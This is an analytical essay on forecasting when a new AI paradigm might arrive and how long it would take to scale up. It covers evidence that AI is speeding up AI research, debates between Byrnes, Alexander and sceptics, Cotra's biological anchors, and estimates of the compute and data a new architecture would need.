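*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. That is a good reason not to forecast what the next architecture will be, but a weaker reason not to estimate how often such shifts happen. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of thousands of fires, while AI has had perhaps half a dozen paradigms, so an estimate of how often they shift is much less reliable.

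The DeepMind researchers also expect paradigm shifts to come in response to the current approach reaching its limits. Alexander agrees that AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with more compute. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. The wait for a new paradigm would then depend on when language models stall, and the years since 2017 would be a poor guide to its length. His "few months" also assumes that one of the existing proposals works. Companies could try LeCun's 2022 design, but if they needed the brain's learning algorithm, they would have nothing to test.

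### Whether AI will shorten the wait

Alexander expects the number of effective researchers to grow even faster once AI contributes to research. Companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure that contribution. AI has clearly sped up AI research, but much of the measured help is with problems where success is easy to check.

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of a general speed-up. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration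 to AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR thinks the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison years. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the analysis. Employees' estimates were far higher, at around 12 times their normal productivity, but Infobae reports that METR gave these informal polls very little weight.

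The most relevant finding for estimating when the idea will arrive is about who has the ideas. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

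OpenAI's evidence is similar. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The company also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety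 monitoring still credited people with all of their main ideas. AI had therefore only just begun to contribute ideas even for improving the current approach.

Epoch AI's October experiment tested invention more directly. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 fell far short of a training method that humans had devised and the models hadn't seen. Both write-ups overstated the results.

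In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an even more open-ended task. They took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within a day, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, abandoning a promising idea after one bad test is a serious weakness in a search for new architectures, since an early version may perform badly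 for reasons unrelated to the idea.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Researchers at Anthropic gave nine of them a problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the strong model's potential that this training recovers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people were tuning old methods while the agents could try anything. Even so, an architecture search might go very fast if researchers could reduce it to a reliable score. The difficulty is finding a score that takes little compute to measure and predicts how a new architecture will do at full scale.

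Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That leaves open how much AI speeds up the search for the next paradigm. If AI has no effect on the search, the median from the Lindy rule stays at nine years. If AI doubles the speed of the search and ideas don't get harder to find, the median falls to four and a half years. If ideas do get harder to find, as in Davidson's researcher-year trials, and the total amount of research would otherwise grow by 20% a year, doubling the yearly effort reduces the median to about six years. All three figures assume that AI will help no more in future than it does now, which seems unlikely.

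### The seven-year dispute

The development lag begins once someone has shown that the idea works. In October 2025, Steven Byrnes debated its length online with a sceptic who thought a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes took "extremely unlikely" to mean a probability below about 10%, and thought 50% was a more sensible starting point.

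His main evidence was the history of language models. He imagined telling someone in 2018 that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and pass almost any written exam, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. That person would have called the prediction absurd, but it came true. He added that a new paradigm would start with advantages language models lacked in 2018, such as far more compute, better software and many more experts in running large training jobs.

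The sceptic replied that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. Even people with short timelines thought AGI was another two to seven years away, which would make the full lag 9 to 14 years. If language models never lead to AGI, their history shows how much AI can improve in seven years, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI. The sceptic also pointed out that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented in 1970 and took about four decades to produce a breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun has said that his programme, published in 2022, would need at least a decade and probably much more.

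Both sides are partly right, but they measure from different starting points. Backpropagation's four decades include a long period when computers were too slow to show what it could do, a delay that a new idea would not face today. Much of LeCun's decade would be spent getting the idea to work at all, which counts as part of the wait for discovery. Neither case shows that a working demonstration would need more than seven years to scale up. The sceptic is right, though, that rapid progress doesn't mean the goal has been reached.

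How long the transformer took to scale up depends on the milestone. Counting from the 2017 paper, GPT-3 arrived after three years, ChatGPT after five, GPT-4 after six and the first reasoning models after seven. The transformer still hasn't reached AGI by Davidson's definition, which covers virtually every cognitive task, so forecasters who use it as a precedent for that milestone know only that the lag is longer than nine years.

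### How much of the lag existing data centres remove

Alexander thinks the lag after the next breakthrough will be much shorter. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up". If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

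Existing chips could save years in scaling up a candidate that needs a lot of compute. Suppose researchers first show that an architecture works with 10^20 FLOP, and it needs 10^26 FLOP for advanced AI. Enough chips for the larger run already exist, since training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore wouldn't have to wait the 8.6 years it would take for the compute used in the largest runs to grow from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP at the recent rate of 5× a year.

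AI chips are in heavy use, however, and demand for them still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. To scale up a new architecture, a company would have to take capacity away from products that earn money or from models that it knows will improve. It could afford to do this for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, but deciding to do it for an architecture with no scaling curve is harder.

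Problems other than a shortage of chips also slowed the transformer. Alexander lists training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, and without it there would have been no ChatGPT, however much compute OpenAI had. Researchers also spent two years training models on too little data because they followed a mistaken scaling formula. A new architecture would have its own version of these problems, and researchers would probably find many of them only by training larger models. Going from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP a hundredfold at a time would take three steps, which is a year and a half at six months a step, or three years at a year a step. So Alexander is probably right that existing data centres would remove most of a compute-limited lag, but scaling up "quickly" could still take several years.

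He also assumes that the new architecture runs well on the chips that companies already own. *From AGI to ASI* mentions spiking neurons, neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on the brain) and analog computing as possible parts of a paradigm shift. An architecture that depended on any of these might need new factories before it could scale up. Much of today's training software might not suit it either. This objection also came up in the debate with Byrnes, who accepted that only some of the tools would carry over.

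### Byrnes's case for a very short lag

Byrnes expects a short lag even without large data centres, because he thinks brain-like AGI would need little compute or further research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. That is at least 30,000 times as much work. Byrnes puts the calendar time at no more than two years, in which 15 people could do 30 person-years of work.

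Byrnes's argument rests on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but still leaves them a long way to go to get beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, and any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from becoming impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

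In a long reply to Byrnes's essay, a commenter disputes this. The commenter thinks the first working versions would be much less efficient than the brain, and that developers would combine them with language models and run them on large clusters. On this view, the new paradigm would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, as Byrnes expects people will eventually do. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, and points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the research behind it took many years.

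That last point is the most damaging to Byrnes's estimate, because it means a simple algorithm could still take people a lot of work to get right. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have already written some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which researchers could draw on once they understood the broad outline. Those papers would help only with an algorithm that closely resembles the brain's, so his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years shouldn't be used for other candidates, such as LeCun's world models.

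Byrnes's two-year figure also leaves out the period before the paradigm does anything impressive. He expects that period to involve a great deal of work, and thinks the paradigm will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do things that language models can't. His guess that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away includes this early period. He defends the lower end by noting that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He doubts that anyone will build AGI in under five years, given the state of the research, and doesn't rule out that it will take until after 2050.

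The Lindy rule assigns much less probability to the middle period. With s = 9, it gives a 36% chance that a new transformer-sized idea arrives within five years, a 38% chance that it takes 5 to 25 years and a 26% chance that it takes longer, before adding any lag. Byrnes's narrower range comes from his own judgement of how far brain-like AI research has got. A forecaster who doesn't share that judgement has no reason to use his range, and one who adopts his two-year lag has to count the idea's years of obscurity as part of the wait for discovery.

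## Estimating training compute without a curve

The development lag depends partly on how much compute the new architecture needs. Without a scaling curve, forecasters estimate this from anchors, usually natural processes that produced intelligence and whose computation they can roughly count. They also look for lower and upper bounds, amounts of compute that would be too little or more than enough.

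The best-known attempt is Cotra's (2020) report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that developers were limited to the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work on top of them, so her estimate doesn't describe a new architecture, though people often use it as if it did.

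### How much computation the brain does

Cotra starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate is 10^15.

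Cotra then assumes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would be ten times less efficient than the brain and run at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would take in during one second. The factor of ten is a judgement, based partly on a comparison by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. She allows for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

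This gives the compute needed to run the model. To estimate the compute needed to train it, she also needs the length of training, for which her anchors give values that differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra doubts that 2020 algorithms could learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplies this by 1,000. One reason is that, by Christiano's comparison, human technologies cost roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than nature's versions. Another is that babies may inherit useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like.

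The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons appeared:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP

The last figure is so low because Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. For this anchor, she also assumes that human-designed algorithms are no better than natural selection at finding intelligence.

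Three neural network anchors assume that the unknown system would be a scaled-up version of the networks of 2020. Their formula is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the compute per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The term 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, and H is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to get one useful example. Cotra sets P at about 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. If H is one year (3.2×10^7 seconds), the central values give

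10^16 × 3.2×10^7 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^38 FLOP

Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this long-horizon case is 10^38. The short- and medium-horizon anchors use the same formula with smaller values of H.

In these networks P rises in proportion to F, so training compute grows as F^1.8. If the estimate of F, the compute needed to run the model, is off by three orders of magnitude, the estimate of training compute will be off by more than five.

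The genome anchor keeps the same F and a long horizon but reduces P to 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Cotra doubts they could do it soon, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100. She also checks the idea against mice, whose genome is about as big as ours. If genome size determined the cost, researchers in 2020 could have spent about $2 million to train a roughly mouse-sized model to pick up new video games as fast as people do, but nobody had done so.

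| Anchor | Assumption about the algorithm | Median FLOP | Spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learns like a child, but 1,000 times less efficiently | 10^28 | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, with a longer upper tail | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A bigger 2020 network; each example takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | More than 5 orders of magnitude either way from F alone | 20% |
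| Genome | As few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | Narrower than the neural network anchors | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | As for short horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | As for short horizon | 15% |
| Evolution | No better than natural selection | 10^41 | Standard deviation of at least 5 orders of magnitude, with a longer lower tail | 10% |
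| None of these | Needs more than every anchor predicts | Above 10^41 | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. She could accept 25% but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%, because AI had already achieved a lot with far less computation than evolution used. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft with about 10^23 FLOP, less than she estimated all animal brains together perform in one second. If AI needed as much compute as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

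Anchors with lower medians than the medium-horizon one have 35% of the weight, and another 35% lies above it, so the centre of her whole distribution is close to 3×10^34 FLOP. She chose the weights by judgement. (Anyone who wants to reuse them should take them from the original report. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.)

All six anchors except the evolution anchor depend on the same estimate of how much computation the human brain does, so they are not independent evidence. If the brain does a tenth as much computation as Cotra estimates, the lifetime and genome medians fall tenfold, and the medium-horizon median falls about 60-fold, to 5×10^32.

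### Which anchors are bounds

Cotra calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It assumes a model larger than the brain, very long training examples and no shortcuts. She gives an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, so the anchor is a soft upper bound, which she expects to hold but which could fail. The evolution anchor is a higher upper bound. The medium-horizon anchor is her central guess. The genome anchor is a guess about a differently built system, and its estimate happens to be close to the medium-horizon one. The short-horizon anchor is an optimistic guess about ordinary networks.

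The lifetime anchor is the lowest of the six, but it isn't a lower bound, because an algorithm could be more efficient than the brain, at least on particular tasks. Christiano has pointed out that playing chess far better than any human takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. He thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but it isn't clear how much better.

Cotra did cut off the low end of her distribution, for a different reason. She argued that if 10^23 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 to zero and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

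Removing the low end of Cotra's distribution makes sense for the algorithms of 2020, which companies had tried at that scale, but not for an algorithm that nobody has found or that researchers have only trained at small sizes. The failure of transformers to become transformative at 10^23 FLOP is almost no evidence about what a different learning algorithm could do with the same compute. A forecaster who uses the distribution for a candidate architecture should therefore restore the low end.

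### How the evolution bound can fail

The evolution anchor may be too low to be a safe upper bound on training compute. Evolution produced human intelligence, so repeating all its computation should produce it again. But Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, and a repeat of evolution would need more than that. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the objections and their estimated effects.

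| Change to the evolution anchor | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original | 10^41 FLOP |
| Add a modest simulated environment | Still about 10^41 |
| Convert all the sunlight Earth received into computation, at the efficiency of the human body or brain | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 |
| The same, at the physical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
| Allow for selection effects | Up to 10^47 |
| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

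The environment is the most obvious omission. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution has to include a world for the animals to live in. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating the environment would add at least 5×10^27 FLOP and possibly more than 4×10^29. Both figures are negligible next to 10^41, but nobody knows how detailed the world has to be.

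The total depends heavily on how much compute the environment needs. The animals in Cotra's estimate together use 10^25 FLOP per second. Using the same amount again for the environment would only double the total, and would provide 2×10^12 FLOP per second for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, enough for video-game physics. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own 10^11 FLOP per second of surroundings, the total would rise ten-million-fold, to 10^48 FLOP.

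The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid the question by counting energy. He calculated that all the sunlight that reached Earth could have powered 10^45 FLOP at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this assumed far too much efficiency in nature and used the efficiency of the human brain and body instead, which brought the total slightly below Cotra's original figure. Their version is a reasonable limit on how much computing organisms could have done, but simulating those organisms could take far more, because a digital computer can need vastly more operations to imitate a physical process than the energy in that process would suggest. The estimate for simulating every molecule is 15 orders of magnitude above Erdil's.

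Selection effects are a separate problem. We can only observe a planet on which evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. If only one in a million planets like ours produces intelligence, rerunning evolution would take about a million attempts on average, which adds six orders of magnitude to the compute estimate. That is also the largest correction for this effect in Ahuja and Schmidt's review.

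Other considerations lower the estimate. Engineers could use smaller populations than nature did and reward intelligence more directly, since many animals died young for reasons unrelated to how clever they were. Cotra knew about these possible reductions but left them out, partly to offset compute she hadn't counted. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn thinks the anchor should get a weight of only 3% because evolution is such an inefficient search method.

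Raising the estimated compute needed to rerun evolution from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP barely changes the chance that advanced AI arrives soon, since both figures are more than 14 orders of magnitude above today's largest known training run. The change does matter to someone who is confident of advanced AI this century because developers will eventually be able to afford a rerun of evolution, since that argument relies on 10^41 FLOP being enough.

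### Does an anchor tell us anything about a different algorithm?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He compares Cotra's report to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and predicted strong AI by about 2010. Computers did get faster, but nobody knew how to turn that much computing power into intelligence. Yudkowsky's general objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain and an AI both use computation, as a bird and a rocket both use energy, but the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs unless they use it in similar ways.

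He therefore expects Cotra's numbers to be wildly wrong for whatever method first produces AGI. That method may not even have the properties she estimates, such as a parameter count that determines how many examples the system needs. If AGI arrives around 2040, he thinks its makers will get there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, concedes much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, that compute probably isn't the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make her huge training runs unnecessary. But he thinks the estimates are useful as bounds, because once developers can afford a brute-force route, someone will probably have succeeded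 by that route or a cheaper one. He puts a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2060 and would find it hard to understand anyone who said less than 25% or more than 75%.

Cotra makes the same argument in her report, but doesn't treat her result purely as a bound. In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's response to Yudkowsky, she says it is most reasonable to read it as "a rough central estimate". She thinks routes that need less compute would make her estimate too high, while other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable training data, would make it too low, and she can't tell which effect is larger.

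The bounds argument works only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Transformer-based models have gone far beyond GPT-4, though with the help of reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky's prediction didn't cover. This makes it more likely that the current approach could reach advanced AI with some finite amount of compute, but doesn't show how much.

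Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. Yudkowsky thinks it shows that the method fails. Karnofsky thinks it will look impressively good if transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, because most people in 1988 thought the subject wasn't worth discussing. That is a fair defence of the date, but it is weak evidence for Moravec's reasoning, since the date could be close by luck.

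Both arguments apply to a candidate architecture, but they concern different quantities. Yudkowsky is right that an anchor based on scaled-up 2020 networks gives almost no information about how much compute a brain-like algorithm or a world model would need. Karnofsky's bound is on the compute needed by the most efficient approach anyone finds. If the candidate needed 10^45 FLOP and the current approach needed 10^30, the bound would still hold and the candidate wouldn't matter.

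### One gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes uses the brain differently. He expects AI to be brain-like, so he doesn't add a large penalty for a worse algorithm. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks how much compute would be needed to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the knowledge of how to build one becomes widespread.

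He begins with Carlsmith's range and lowers it. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk. He also thinks one FLOP per signal is enough. In one plausible account of how cortical neurons work, the relevant operations are just a few logical ANDs and ORs. This leaves 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second.

Byrnes argues that the true figure may be much lower, because Carlsmith's method estimates the compute needed to simulate neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop thousands of times more work than multiplying them directly. Similarly, programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a computer chip. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 100, though he admits he gives no justification for the number.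 He calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU (graphics chip) from 2022, can do 8.3×10^13. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with that chip could run human-level AI at human speed.

He notes that raising a competent engineer takes about 20 years, so training takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP per second, 20 years comes to 6×10^22 FLOP. A single RTX 4090 would need about 24 years to do that, so training on one chip in a reasonable time requires at least part of the factor of 100.

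In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a new AI paradigm to need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough even for training from scratch. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5×10^21 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 about a year at full speed.

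| Estimate | Training FLOP | Orders of magnitude below Cotra's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, centre of the distribution | 3×10^34 | 0 |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 6.5 |
| Cotra, one childhood with no penalty | 10^24 | 10.5 |
| Byrnes, 20 years at his upper bound | 6×10^22 | 11.7 |
| Byrnes, a thousandth of a 2022 language model | 2.5×10^21 | 13.1 |

Most of the gap, about ten orders of magnitude, comes from the length of training. Byrnes allows 20 years of experience, while Cotra's central figures imply about 95 billion years. The other two orders of magnitude come from running the model, where Byrnes's upper bound is 100 times lower than Cotra's figure of 10^16. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because Cotra's is for the algorithms of 2020 and Byrnes's is for one that nobody has written yet. They do disagree about which sort of algorithm will succeed first.

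Several objections to Byrnes's estimate concern hardware. A commenter on his essay points out that an RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while brain activity is sparse, with few neurons firing at once. The researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. He made the change after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books almost by heart.

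Even if Cannell is right, his correction raises Byrnes's estimate by only about three orders of magnitude, which leaves it far below Cotra's. Byrnes's own leading doubt is more serious. Researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain so efficient and build a human-level system that makes up for it with brute force. The brain is proof that this much compute is enough for the brain's algorithm to learn, starting from whatever evolution built in. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the built-in part by trial and error. Someone who thinks evolution contributed much more than that should add several orders of magnitude to Byrnes's estimate.

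### Turning anchors into a distribution

Forecasters should combine anchors on a logarithmic scale. A weighted average of Cotra's six medians in plain FLOP would be about 10^40, because the evolution anchor would dominate the other five despite its weight of 10%. Averaging their logarithms gives about 4×10^34. But any average hides how widely the anchors differ, so it's better to keep the whole distribution.

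To do this, the forecaster gives each hypothesis a median m (the logarithm of its FLOP figure), a standard deviation s in orders of magnitude and a weight w. If each has a bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale, then

P(C is enough) = sum of w × Φ((log₁₀ C − m)/s)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a value falls below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The table shows an example for a brain-like algorithm that nobody has found. The last column gives the chance that 5×10^26 FLOP, the compute used for Grok 4, would be enough.

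| Hypothesis | m | s | Weight | Chance that 5×10^26 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as efficient as the brain | 23 | 1.5 | 30% | 99% |
| Brain-like, but the first versions waste compute | 27 | 2 | 40% | 44% |
| No better than Cotra's central estimate | 34.5 | 4 | 20% | 3% |
| Out of reach at any plausible scale | – | – | 10% | 0% |

The weighted total is 48%. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the first row to the third reduces it to 29%. Nobody has data that could settle whether the first row's weight should be 30% or 10%, so a forecaster should publish both totals.

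Sometimes a forecaster has two bounds and no good reason to favour any value between them. A flat distribution on the logarithmic scale then gives every order of magnitude the same probability:

P(C is enough) = (log C − log L)/(log U − log L)

If the distribution is flat across orders of magnitude, with Byrnes's 6×10^22 as the lower bound and the evolution anchor's 10^41 as the upper bound, each order of magnitude gets about 5.5%, and the chance that 5×10^26 is enough is 21%. Cotra uses flat distributions like this for the effective horizon within each of her three ranges.

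A flat distribution is defensible if the forecaster has a real argument for each end and can't rank the values in between. It isn't neutral, though, because the answer depends on the bounds. Raising U to 10^47 to allow for selection effects lowers the 21% to 16%, and lowering L to 2.5×10^21 raises it to 27%. Neither bound is firm, so it would be sensible to put perhaps 10% of the probability beyond each end. A flat distribution would be a bad choice for someone who finds Byrnes's argument or Cotra's medium horizon convincing, because it would ignore that judgement. The distribution also needs updating once people start training the candidate. If a well-tuned run at 10^24 FLOP falls clearly short, the forecaster should remove the probability below that level and scale up the rest.

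Cotra reserved 10% probability for the possibility that 2020 algorithms need more compute than any anchor predicts. For a candidate architecture, the probability reserved for "out of reach" also has to cover the chance that the idea doesn't work at any scale. If the forecaster already allowed for that chance when setting the candidate's mixture weight, subtracting it here would count it twice.

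## Estimating how much data and experience it would need

A candidate architecture could need no more compute than developers can buy today and still take years to train, because the data doesn't exist or someone has to collect it in real time. A robot that learns only from its own attempts to tidy kitchens gets one hour of experience per hour, however fast its chips are. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) lists fields where data is already hard to produce. Models that imitate physics simulations need a run of the slow simulation for every training example, and medical-imaging models need experts to label scans. Even text is becoming scarce relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows 4× a year.

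Forecasters need to estimate sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of competence in some domain. If one program masters a game in two hours of play and another needs 200 hours, the first is 100 times as sample-efficient, even if it uses far more compute for each hour of play.

### The effective horizon

In Cotra's neural network anchors, the data requirement depends heavily on the effective horizon, H, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Epoch AI suggests that if a model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence. If the model runs a company, it might take a year to tell whether its strategy was good.

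The table keeps Cotra's central figure of 6.5×10^14 training examples and changes only H.

| Effective horizon | Total experience | Training compute | Time for a million robots to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 million years | 6.5×10^30 FLOP | 20 years |
| 1 hour | 74 billion years | 2.3×10^34 FLOP | 74,000 years |
| 1 year | 650 trillion years | 2×10^38 FLOP | 650 million years |

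Moving H from a second to a year multiplies the requirement by about 32 million. Cotra called H her largest source of uncertainty.

The last column assumes that the robots work around the clock at human speed. Even in the first row, collecting the data could take longer than reaching the required compute. The largest training runs would reach 6.5×10^30 FLOP in about six years if they kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4's level, and the robots would then need another 14 years to finish collecting the data.

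H depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. A world model that predicts the next moment of a video gets feedback on each prediction almost immediately, even if it is being trained for a job that takes a year. A chess program that can evaluate a position halfway through a game can learn from that evaluation before the game ends. So the forecaster should ask what feedback the candidate learns from and how often it arrives. For LeCun's design, feedback on predictions would be frequent, but feedback on whether a long plan was wise might still be rare.

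### A human lifetime of experience

The billion seconds in Cotra's lifetime anchor include sleep. Someone awake 16 hours a day has had about 380 million waking seconds by age 18. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood.

GPT-3 trained on 5×10^11 tokens, according to Frank (2023), or 2,500 times as many as a person gets. Patel estimates that current frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many as a person gets. The gap has widened while the models improved. Patel thinks more and better data caused most of the improvement and doubts that sample efficiency has risen much.

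*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap between deep learning and humans comes from unfair comparisons. The most obvious thing these comparisons leave out is the prior knowledge people bring to a task. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed a simple video game so that objects such as ladders and monsters were no longer recognisable. The time players needed to finish rose from less than two minutes to more than 20.

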